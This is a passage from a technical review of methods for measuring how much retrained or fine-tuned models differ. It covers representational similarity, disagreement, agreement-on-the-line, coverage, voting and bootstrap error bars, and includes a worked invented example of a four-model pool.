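The table shows some of the results for BERT classifying the sentiment of film reviews and ResNet-18 classifying photographs into 100 classes. The output columns use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Higher values are better for every measure. The Jaccard similarity here compares lists of nearest neighbors.

| Measure | BERT, accuracy gap | BERT, outputs | ResNet-18, accuracy gap | ResNet-18, outputs |
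|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.11 | 0.36 |

For BERT, CKA had no useful relation to the accuracy gap but a moderate one to the difference in outputs. Testing against the accuracy gap alone would have missed that CKA contgives some information about which models behave alike. For ResNet-18, CKA scored similarly on both targets, but the ranking of the measures still differed between them.

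PWCCA was the best of the three main measures on HANS but the worst here. This may be partly because the sentiment validation set has only 872 sentences for BERT's 768 units, which is few enough to inflate any CCA score.

No measure was best for language, vision and graphs alike. Over all six tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision, and neighbor-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. For predicting differences in outputs specifically, Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision, distance correlation for language and representational similarity analysis for graphs. The last two, like CKA, compare how inputs relate to one another within each model.

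These two tests used ordinary test data, so the measures that did best in them may not be the best predictors of behavior under shift. The pairs also overlap, which makes the correlations less certain than they would be if the same number of pairs were independent.

Another test in the benchmark is closer to distribution shift. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five models on data with an artificial feature that indicated the correct label, and varied the feature's reliability between groups. They then compared the models' representations on test inputs where the feature was random. A good measure should give models from the same group higher similarity than models from different groups. For ResNet-18, CKA, Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity all separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. For BERT, no measure scored above 0.64, and CKA scored 0.38.

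So representational measures can sometimes detect that models rely on different features. In this test, however, the differences came from deliberately altered training data, and someone had to know which feature to randomize in the test inputs. In a pool of reruns with an unsuspected weakness, the training data hasn't been deliberately altered and nobody knows which feature to randomize.

### Training settings that change representations and predictions together

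Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, included shifted inputs in their comparison. They trained classifiers on four datasets of small images, varying the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how many examples each step uses). For every setting, they trained several copies with different seeds and stopped them at the same accuracy. They then used SVCCA to measure how similar the copies' representations were. To measure how much the copies' predictions varied, they took the standard deviation of the predictions on each input and averaged it over the inputs.

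Models trained with lower learning rates and larger batches had more similar representations and less varied predictions, on ordinary and shifted images. This is evidence that SVCCA can indicate which training recipe will yield a more diverse pool. It doesn't show that SVCCA can identify the two most different models within a pool, because the comparison is between training settings, which could affect representations and predictions separately.

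In a further experiment, Heljakka and colleagues selected the 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets on which predictions varied least. Variation in predictions on those inputs did not indicate which training settings would produce varied predictions on the full dataset. SVCCA, computed on the same inputs, correlated strongly with the variation in predictions on the full dataset. Comparing representations may therefore detect diversity even on inputs that are too easy to produce disagreement, which would help a developer who has only ordinary data. However, the selection favors SVCCA, because choosing inputs on which predictions vary little removes most of the information that a measure based on predictions could use.

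Heljakka and colleagues also argue that models with different predictions always have different representations, and that models with different representations would make different predictions on some input. Neither claim holds in general, as the earlier examples of shared hidden layers and unused units show.

### Disagreement on ordinary inputs and on challenge items

The most direct alternative is to count disagreements on ordinary inputs and assume that models that differ more there will differ more elsewhere. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides relevant data from 25 copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each copy five times per task and compared models that shared a pretraining seed with models that did not.

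On ordinary test data, pairs of models gave the same answer to more than 90 percent of inputs for most tasks. The main exception was RTE, a small entailment dataset, where they agreed on 73 to 74 percent. On CoLA, where models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, agreement across pretraining seeds was 89.7 percent. The table shows disagreement for the models fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Test inputs | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
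|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| HANS, all items | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| HANS, items that are not entailments | 11.7% | 18.1% |

A different pretraining seed adds 3.5 points of disagreement on ordinary inputs and 6.4 points on the HANS items that the shortcuts get wrong, an increase of about 55 percent in both cases. Disagreement on ordinary inputs therefore correctly indicated which kind of pair would be more diverse on HANS and by what factor, although it understated the difference in points. This is encouraging, but it compares two averages on one task. It doesn't show that the individual pairs that disagree most on ordinary inputs also disagree most on HANS.

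The disagreement rate also doesn't show which pretraining seeds produced the better models, even though accuracy on these HANS items varied by nearly 20 points depending on the seed. Much of the agreement is probably on wrong answers, because BERT models of this kind usually fail such items.

Pretraining seeds also affected a test of gender bias. Sellam and colleagues trained five models from each pretraining seed to work out which person a pronoun refers to, then calculated a bias score for each model. The average scores for the seeds varied by 0.11 around a mean of 0.45. The variation would have been about 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference. To compute error bars on such results, they resample both the seeds and the test inputs.

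### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When models differ in accuracy, their agreement can help predict how accurate they will be under shift. Across many kinds of shift, models with higher accuracy on ordinary data also have higher accuracy on shifted data, and the two accuracies, suitably transformed, lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. Fitting that line normally requires labels for the shifted data. Baek et al. (2022) found that when accuracies follow a line, the agreement rates of pairs of models follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept, a pattern they called agreement-on-the-line. Since measuring agreement requires no labels, the agreement line can be used to estimate the accuracy line without labeling the shifted data.

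Saxena, Kim and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, give the relation as

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

with the same a and b when agreement replaces accuracy on both sides. The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. For example, 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

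Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90 percent of ordinary inputs and 75 percent of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80 and 63 percent. After the probit conversion, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.78 and an intercept of −0.32. For a model with 85 percent accuracy on ordinary inputs, the line predicts about 69 percent on shifted ones. In practice, one fits the line to many pairs.

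The method works only for some shifts. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, for instance, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line. A developer can detect such cases without labels because the agreement rates will also be scattered. Saxena and colleagues excluded shifts where the linear fit had an R² of 0.95 or less.

Where the fit was good, the estimates were often accurate. For a varied collection of language models, the average error was between 1.6 and 6.3 percent of the true score on question answering, and 2.9 percent on SNLI, another collection of entailment problems. Errors were larger for images, up to about 18 percent with the same version of the method. Using the agreement rate itself as an estimate of accuracy produced errors of 23 to 27 percent on question answering, because models that agree under shift are often wrong together.

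### Why the line helps little in a pool of equals

A candidate pool that has passed an accuracy screen varies too little in ordinary accuracy for this method to work well. In its basic form, the method predicts each model's accuracy on shifted data from its ordinary accuracy alone, so models with the same ordinary accuracy get the same prediction. The 100 BERT models were within 1.2 points of one another on ordinary MNLI data. For these models, the line from the example would predict accuracies on shifted data spanning only 1.4 points, but their actual accuracies on the most variable HANS category spanned 50 points.

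The line is also hard to fit if all the models and pairs have nearly the same values on ordinary data, because the points then form a cluster that almost any slope fits equally well. Saxena and colleagues trained their models for different lengths of time to get the range of accuracies they needed for a meaningful line.

A developer could add some weaker models just to fit the line, then use it to estimate how far the whole pool's accuracy is likely to fall. That may be enough to decide that none of the candidates is good enough. It wouldn't help much in choosing among them, because underspecification shows up as departures from the line, which the basic method treats as noise.

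### Which random choices make fine-tuned models differ

Saxena and colleagues' work is also relevant to building a pool. They fine-tuned large pretrained models, varying one random choice at a time: the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the random 10 percent of the data that each model was trained on.

Agreement reliably lay on the same line as accuracy only when the models had different starting weights. With the other two choices, accuracy fell on shifted data but agreement stayed close to its level on ordinary data, because the models made largely the same new mistakes. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, as a percentage of the true value.

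| What varied | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Choice of training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

This suggests that shuffling the data produces little functional diversity in pools of lightly fine-tuned models. The contrast was smaller when Saxena and colleagues updated all the weights instead of only the final layer, and it disappears for networks trained from scratch.

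All the classifiers in this table's image experiments used the same fixed representation from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, so representational measures at that layer could not have distinguished the diverse pool from the uniform ones.

Varying the starting weights may help less as training gets longer. When only a linear final layer is trained, runs from different starting points usually move toward similar solutions, so some of the disagreement could come from models that have not finished learning. Teney and colleagues saw almost no effect of the seed when they retrained only the final classifier on tissue images. It is therefore worth checking whether the disagreement remains among candidates that pass the accuracy screen.

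### Using the full probabilities

Comparing the models' full probabilities might make agreement a better predictor than counting labels does. Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, tested this with 19 image classifiers, which form 171 pairs, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of the similar 100-class collection CIFAR-100. One of their measures was the Hellinger distance, which for probabilities pₖ and qₖ is

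√(½ Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²)

It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.47 for the earlier pair of models with "cow" probabilities of 51 and 99 percent.

On the 22 shifts where every measure followed a line closely, the Hellinger distance gave the best accuracy estimates in 17. Most of these were mild corruptions. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, including those with a poor fit, counting labels had the lowest median error, at 8.1 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for the Hellinger distance and 16.6 percent for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Using full probabilities improves the estimates when the fit is close but can make them worse when it isn't. It also changes the definition of error, because a correct answer given with low confidence counts as partly wrong.

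The relation between ordinary and shifted data weakened for all the measures as the models' probabilities became less well calibrated. This included counting labels, even though it ignores the probabilities.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Disagreement usually rises on shifted data, but the rise alone does not show that the models rely on different features. Abe and co-authors (2022) found that disagreement among ensemble members did not differ between ordinary and shifted data once they accounted for each member's own uncertainty.

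Uncertainty alone can raise disagreement between models. A classifier typically computes a score s and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose two models' scores always differ by 1. On a clear photograph of a cow, the scores are 2.5 and 3.5, and the probabilities are 92 and 97 percent. On a blurred one, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, and the probabilities are 38 and 62 percent. The scores still differ by 1, but the difference in probability is five times as large and the models now assign different labels.

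Schirmer and colleagues found similar results for some shifts. They used disagreement to tell corrupted images from ordinary ones and measured how often a corrupted image scored higher than an ordinary one. For the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions, the corrupted image scored higher 83.5 percent of the time with the Hellinger distance, 82.9 percent with a score based only on the highest predicted probability, and 79.5 percent with disagreement between labels. On CIFAR-100, the best disagreement measure beat the best confidence-based score by about two points.

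A developer can apply the same control by comparing ordinary and shifted inputs on which the models' average confidence is equal. If disagreement is still higher on the shifted inputs, uncertainty alone doesn't explain the difference.

The 100 BERT models' scores on HANS varied more than uncertainty alone can explain. If the models had merely been unsure and flipped between answers at random, they would have disagreed on many items but scored about the same overall. In the most variable category, which has 5,000 items, random flips would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between models, but the observed figure was 12. Scores on a challenge set can therefore show a consistent difference between models, which a rise in the average disagreement rate can't establish.

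### Putting the measures on the same pool

None of these studies tests disagreement, representational distance and a challenge set on the same pool, so their results can't be used to rank the three. For example, the Procrustes correlation of 0.55 doesn't show that representations predict HANS better than a second challenge set does, even though D'Amour and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.2 between HANS and another word-overlap test in their own pool of BERT models. The pools differ, and Ding and colleagues' test starts from the model already known to be best on HANS, whereas the correlation between two challenge sets uses no such knowledge.

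The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues released would allow a fairer comparison. One could again use the best model on HANS as the reference and measure how often every other model disagrees with it on the 9,815 held-out MNLI examples. Two of these models disagree on 6.9 percent of those examples on average, so each disagreement rate would have a standard error of about 0.26 points. If the rates correlated with the accuracy gaps on HANS as strongly as Procrustes distance does, there would be little reason to extract representations from such a pool.

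The challenge-set measure would be each model's gap from the same reference on a different test of word overlap. All three measures would then have the same starting point and the same target. Repeating the comparison with several targets would matter more than measuring one target more precisely, because the results of Ding and colleagues changed so much between HANS, antonyms and numbers.

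## From pairwise scores to a verdict on the pool, with a worked example

Comparing models in pairs soon produces more scores than a developer can weigh one by one. A few summaries of those scores are enough for a decision, but the right summaries depend on whether the developer will choose one model or let several vote.

### Summaries for choosing and for voting

The mean disagreement over all pairs is the chance that two models drawn from the pool give different labels for a random input. Very different pools can have the same mean. For example, the mean is 20 percent if every pair among five models disagrees on 20 percent of inputs. It is also 20 percent if four of the models are exact copies and the fifth disagrees with them on half of the inputs, because four of the ten pairs then disagree at 50 percent and six at zero. This is why the lowest and highest pairwise values belong next to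 the mean.

Clustering shows which models behave similarly. A simple method starts with each model as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the lowest average disagreement between their members. If that average jumps at some step, the groups that existed just before that merge are distinct clusters.

None of this shows which models are good. A developer who has labeled inputs and wants one model should compare the best model's accuracy with the pool's average accuracy. A random pick achieves the pool's average accuracy on average, so a selection test can improve on it by at most the difference between the two.

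The share of inputs that at least one model gets right is often called oracle accuracy or coverage. It is the accuracy you would get if you always picked a correct model when the pool contained one. It matters for routing, which means choosing a model separately for each input, but a developer who will deploy a single model can't use it.

For voting, the most direct summary is the accuracy of the vote itself. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) explains that a majority vote's error rate can be as high as twice the members' average. The vote is sure to beat the average member only in what the paper calls a competent pool, roughly one in which a majority of models is right more often than a majority is wrong. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) uses the ratio of disagreement to error rate, introduced earlier as a correction for accuracy, to judge the possible gain from voting.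 If the ratio is well below 1, voting can't remove most of the errors, even if the disagreement looks large.

### An invented pool of four models

In this invented pool, models A, B, C and D perform a task with two labels. Each is right on 90 percent of 1,000 ordinary inputs, but on 500 challenge items their accuracies are 20, 24, 70 and 66 percent.

| Pair | CKA, ordinary inputs | Disagreement, ordinary inputs | Disagreement, challenge items |
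|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | about 0.96 | 4% | 8% |
| C–D | about 0.96 | 4% | 12% |
| A–C | about 0.96 | 6% | 54% |
| A–D | about 0.96 | 6% | 50% |
| B–C | about 0.96 | 6% | 50% |
| B–D | about 0.96 | 6% | 48% |

A reader who saw only the two columns for ordinary inputs would probably have concluded that the four models were interchangeable, because the mean disagreement is 5.3 percent, the CKA scores are all alike, and accuracy doesn't favor any of them. That reader might have deployed whichever model finished training first. Half of the time that would have been A or B, which fail on more than three quarters of the challenge items.

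The reader might also have combined the four models by majority vote, with a coin toss to settle ties. Suppose all four are wrong on 70 of the ordinary inputs, only A and B on 10, only C and D on another 10, and each model alone on a different 20. The vote is then right 92 percent of the time, two percentage points more than any single model.

On 20 inputs in the ordinary data, A and B give one label and C and D give the other, while no input splits the pool into pairs any other way. That pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Labeling those 20 inputs wouldn't show which pair is better, because each pair is right on 10 of them, but reading them might suggest what to test.

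### The same pool on the challenge items

Calculating coverage and voting accuracy requires each model's answer to every item. The table gives one set of answers that fits the accuracies and disagreement rates above.

| Models that are right | Share of the 500 items |
|---|---|
| All four | 18% |
| B, C and D | 1% |
| C and D | 43% |
| B and C | 3% |
| B and D | 2% |
| C only | 5% |
| A only | 2% |
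| D only | 2% |
| None | 24% |

Different sets of answers with the same accuracies and disagreement rates can have coverage anywhere from 74 to 78 percent, so the pairwise figures don't determine it. The summaries for this set of answers are as follows.

| Summary | Ordinary inputs | Challenge items |
|---|---|---|
| Mean disagreement | 5.3% | 37% |
| Lowest and highest pair | 4% and 6% | 8% and 54% |
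| Average accuracy | 90% | 45% |
| Best accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| At least one model right | 93% | 76% |
| Majority vote, ties by coin toss | 92% | 43% |

Two clusters are now obvious. The clustering method merges A with B at 8 percent and C with D at 12 percent, but doesn't merge the two groups until 50.5 percent. On ordinary inputs, the same three merges happen at 4, 4 and 6 percent.

This pool is well worth testing to choose a single model, because the best model, C, scores 25 points above the average. A developer who expects deployment inputs to resemble the challenge items should choose C. The choice between the clusters is clear. Within the better cluster, C is right on 40 items that D gets wrong, and D is right on 20 that C gets wrong, so C leads by 4 points with a standard error of about 1.5.

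The vote does worse than the average member. On 48 percent of the items, two models are right and two are wrong, so a coin toss decides. Letting C break the ties raises the vote's score to 65 percent, still below C's own. Mean disagreement is seven times as high as on ordinary inputs, but its ratio to the average error rate rises only from 0.53 to 0.67.

The two clusters disagree often but hardly complement each other. A and C differ on 54 percent of the items, and 50 of those points follow from the gap in their accuracies. A is right where C is wrong on only 2 percent. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) derives a ceiling on what any rule that picks between two models' answers can add to the better one:

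maximum gain = min(m, 1 − m) − Δ/2

Here m is the pair's average accuracy and Δ is the difference between the two models' accuracies. At a fixed average, each extra point of difference lowers the ceiling on the gain by half a point. The ceiling is 20 points for A and C and 30 points for C and D, but perfect picking would actually gain 2 and 4 points.

### Coverage that comes from luck

Coverage can be high even if all the models are the same. Suppose a language model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently every time. At least one of four copies would answer correctly on 97.4 percent of the questions (1 − 0.4⁴), but any rule that chose one copy in advance would still be right on only 60 percent.

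*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) measured how much such luck matters, using 30 answers per model on each problem. For a pool of three models, coverage calculated from one answer per model ranged from 97.4 to 98.6 percent, depending only on which answers the researchers kept. Always using the model with the highest estimated success rate on each problem gave 97.4 percent. For one pair of models, single-answer coverage ranged from 95.2 to 98.0 percent. That 2.8-point spread was several times the 0.58 points that could have been gained by picking the better model for each problem.

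Pools that differ only in seed are especially prone to this error. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) used a "re-deal" test, which redistributes the stored answers among the models to show how large a gap between coverage and the best model would arise by chance. For lightly trained language models that differed in seed or dataset, the re-dealt answers reproduced much of the estimated gap. No rule for combining those models gave a statistically clear improvement. Stronger training on different datasets did produce specialists that the test detected.

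In more varied pools, the gap can be real. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that coverage exceeded the best single model's score by 11.4 to 37.2 points on five benchmarks. With nine models and 5,000 questions, coverage was 82.7 percent with one answer per model, and it stayed close to that when the researchers judged each model by the majority of ten answers. The best router they tested reached only 68.4 percent, so even real coverage can be hard to use.

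### Resampling models and inputs together

Because the pairs share models, an error bar that treats them as independent would be too narrow.

Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap for results that depend on both the models and the inputs. It starts from a table with one row per input and one column per model:

1. Draw as many models as the table contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
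2. Draw the inputs in the same way.
3. Recalculate the summary from the drawn rows and columns.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range of the middle 95 percent of the results.

If each pretraining seed has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure draws pretraining seeds and averages over the runs within each one.

Leaving out either source of variation can make an uncertain result look firm. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 pretrained models for each and 60 occupations as test cases. One method's bias score was 0.064 lower. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.13 when they resampled both.

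Their proof covers averages of scores computed for each model separately, such as accuracy. Disagreement is measured between two models, so it needs an adjustment. When the procedure draws a model twice, the two copies form a pair with zero disagreement, which would lower the expected mean in the four-model example from 37 percent to about 28. The simplest fix is to leave such pairs out. Best accuracy and coverage are also awkward to resample, because C is missing from about a third of the draws.

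Resampling only the 500 challenge items gives a 95 percent interval of about 34 to 40 percent for the mean disagreement. Resampling only the four models, without self-pairs, gives 8 to 54 percent, which is the full range of disagreement across the pairs. Resampling the items as well can only make the result less certain.

The narrow interval is the relevant one for a developer who will choose among exactly these four models, because the developer needs to know how they would do on other inputs of the same kind. Estimating how diverse the pipeline's models are in general requires resampling the models too, and four models are far too few for that.

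### Whether one more candidate adds anything

Coverage is a first way to judge the pool. In the example, C alone covers 70 percent of the challenge items. Adding D raises coverage to 74 percent, and adding A raises it to 76 percent. Adding B doesn't raise it further, because for every item B gets right, at least one other model is also right.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for building a pool this way, each time adding the model that solves the most items the others miss. In its experiments, though, many different pools were nearly as good as the best one, and coverage alone did not improve routing. On a task with two labels, guessing also raises coverage. A model that guessed at random would be right on about half of the 26 percent of items that C and D both miss, which would raise coverage to about 87 percent.

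A candidate can also help coverage and voting to different degrees. When A joins C and D as a third voter, the vote is right on 62 percent of the items, compared with 67 percent when B joins instead. B is therefore the better third voter, even though it adds no coverage. C is right on 70 percent by itself, so a developer who wants the highest accuracy on these items should use C alone.

Judging such a difference requires only the number of answers that change from wrong to right and the number that change from right to wrong. Replacing C with the vote of B, C and D corrects 10 wrong answers but loses 25 right ones, a net loss of 3 points with a standard error of about 1.2. If the developer has tried many combinations, the best one needs to be tested on a fresh set of items.

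*OrchSLM* (2026) combined up to seven small language models. Coverage rose with each added model, but the accuracy of the routed answers typically peaked at three or four. Additional models contributed correct answers but also consistent support for wrong ones, which made the correct answers harder to identify.

The gain from extra voters shrinks quickly when errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses this as a number of effective votes,

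k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine language models used as judges, φ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges already provided 1.96, and the last four added only 0.22. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one dataset and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others.

In the invented pool, φ is about 0.70 on ordinary inputs, so the four models amount to 1.3 effective votes. A fifth model with the same correlation would add about 0.02 of a vote. On the challenge items, the four models amount to 1.8 effective votes even though their combined vote is much less accurate there, because the formula depends on how independent the errors are and not on how many there are.

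Even an unlimited supply of candidates may not help much if their errors are correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyzes models with the same error rate e whose errors arise from normally distributed variables with correlation ρ. As the number of voters grows, the vote's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the limit is 3.5 percent for ρ = 0.5 and 8.8 percent for ρ = 0.9.

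### Measured values for comparison

How much difference to expect depends on what varies between the candidates. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2022) compared 82 image classifiers with a standard ResNet-50. The main comparison used models with 74 to 78 percent accuracy on ImageNet, to keep differences in accuracy from dominating. The table gives the split-error rate for each type of pair and the accuracy after averaging the two models' outputs.

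| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Split-error rate | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training objective | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training dataset | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

Changing the dropout rate, the learning rate or similar settings often made models differ only slightly more than changing the seed did. The largest difference came from ALIGN, which had learned to match images to captions on a separate, much larger dataset, so that row combines the effects of the data and the training objective. The last two rows also contain only two and four models. Split-error rates from a pool with a different accuracy need the corrections described earlier before they can be compared with these.

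Averaging also captured more of the possible gain from split errors when the models in a pair were more different. If we take the ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.5 percent, at least one member of the seed-only pair is right on about 80.6 percent of the images, and averaging achieves about a fifth of the possible 4.1-point gain. For ResNet-50 and ALIGN, at least one model is right on about 87.5 percent, and averaging achieves more than 60 percent of the possible 11-point gain. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute this to specialization. Models trained in different ways tended to be more confident than their partner on the images that only they got right, so the averaged prediction tended to follow the correct model.

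A less accurate candidate can therefore be worth adding. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a classifier that was 82.9 percent accurate and added only models below 77.5 percent, choosing the one that helped most each time. This raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. The most useful first addition differed from the starting classifier in training objective, dataset or both. In the invented pool, B is also less accurate than C, but it would add little to C because C already gets right most of the items that B does.

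CKA would have been a poor measure of these differences. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the ResNet-50's last hidden layer with those of six other models and found that CKA was not well correlated with error consistency. Six comparisons are few, but the result fits the example, in which CKA did not reveal the two clusters.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* used logistic regression to combine 15 language models' probabilities for events on a prediction market. The size of a model's weight in the combined forecast correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but hardly with its accuracy rank (−0.08). Igor Douven, who ran the study, measured independence by correlating each model's squared errors with those of the other 14.

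A large weight didn't always mean that the combined forecast moved in the same direction as the model's. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts did almost as well as the regression on all 15. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.243, compared with 0.241 for the regression and 0.313 for a plain average.

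This evidence is weak. Always answering "50 percent" gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the plain average and every individual model on the 94 test questions. Part of the regression's advantage may come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious, which has little to do with diversity. The rank correlation of 0.48 also falls just short of the roughly 0.52 needed to pass the usual 5 percent test with 15 models.
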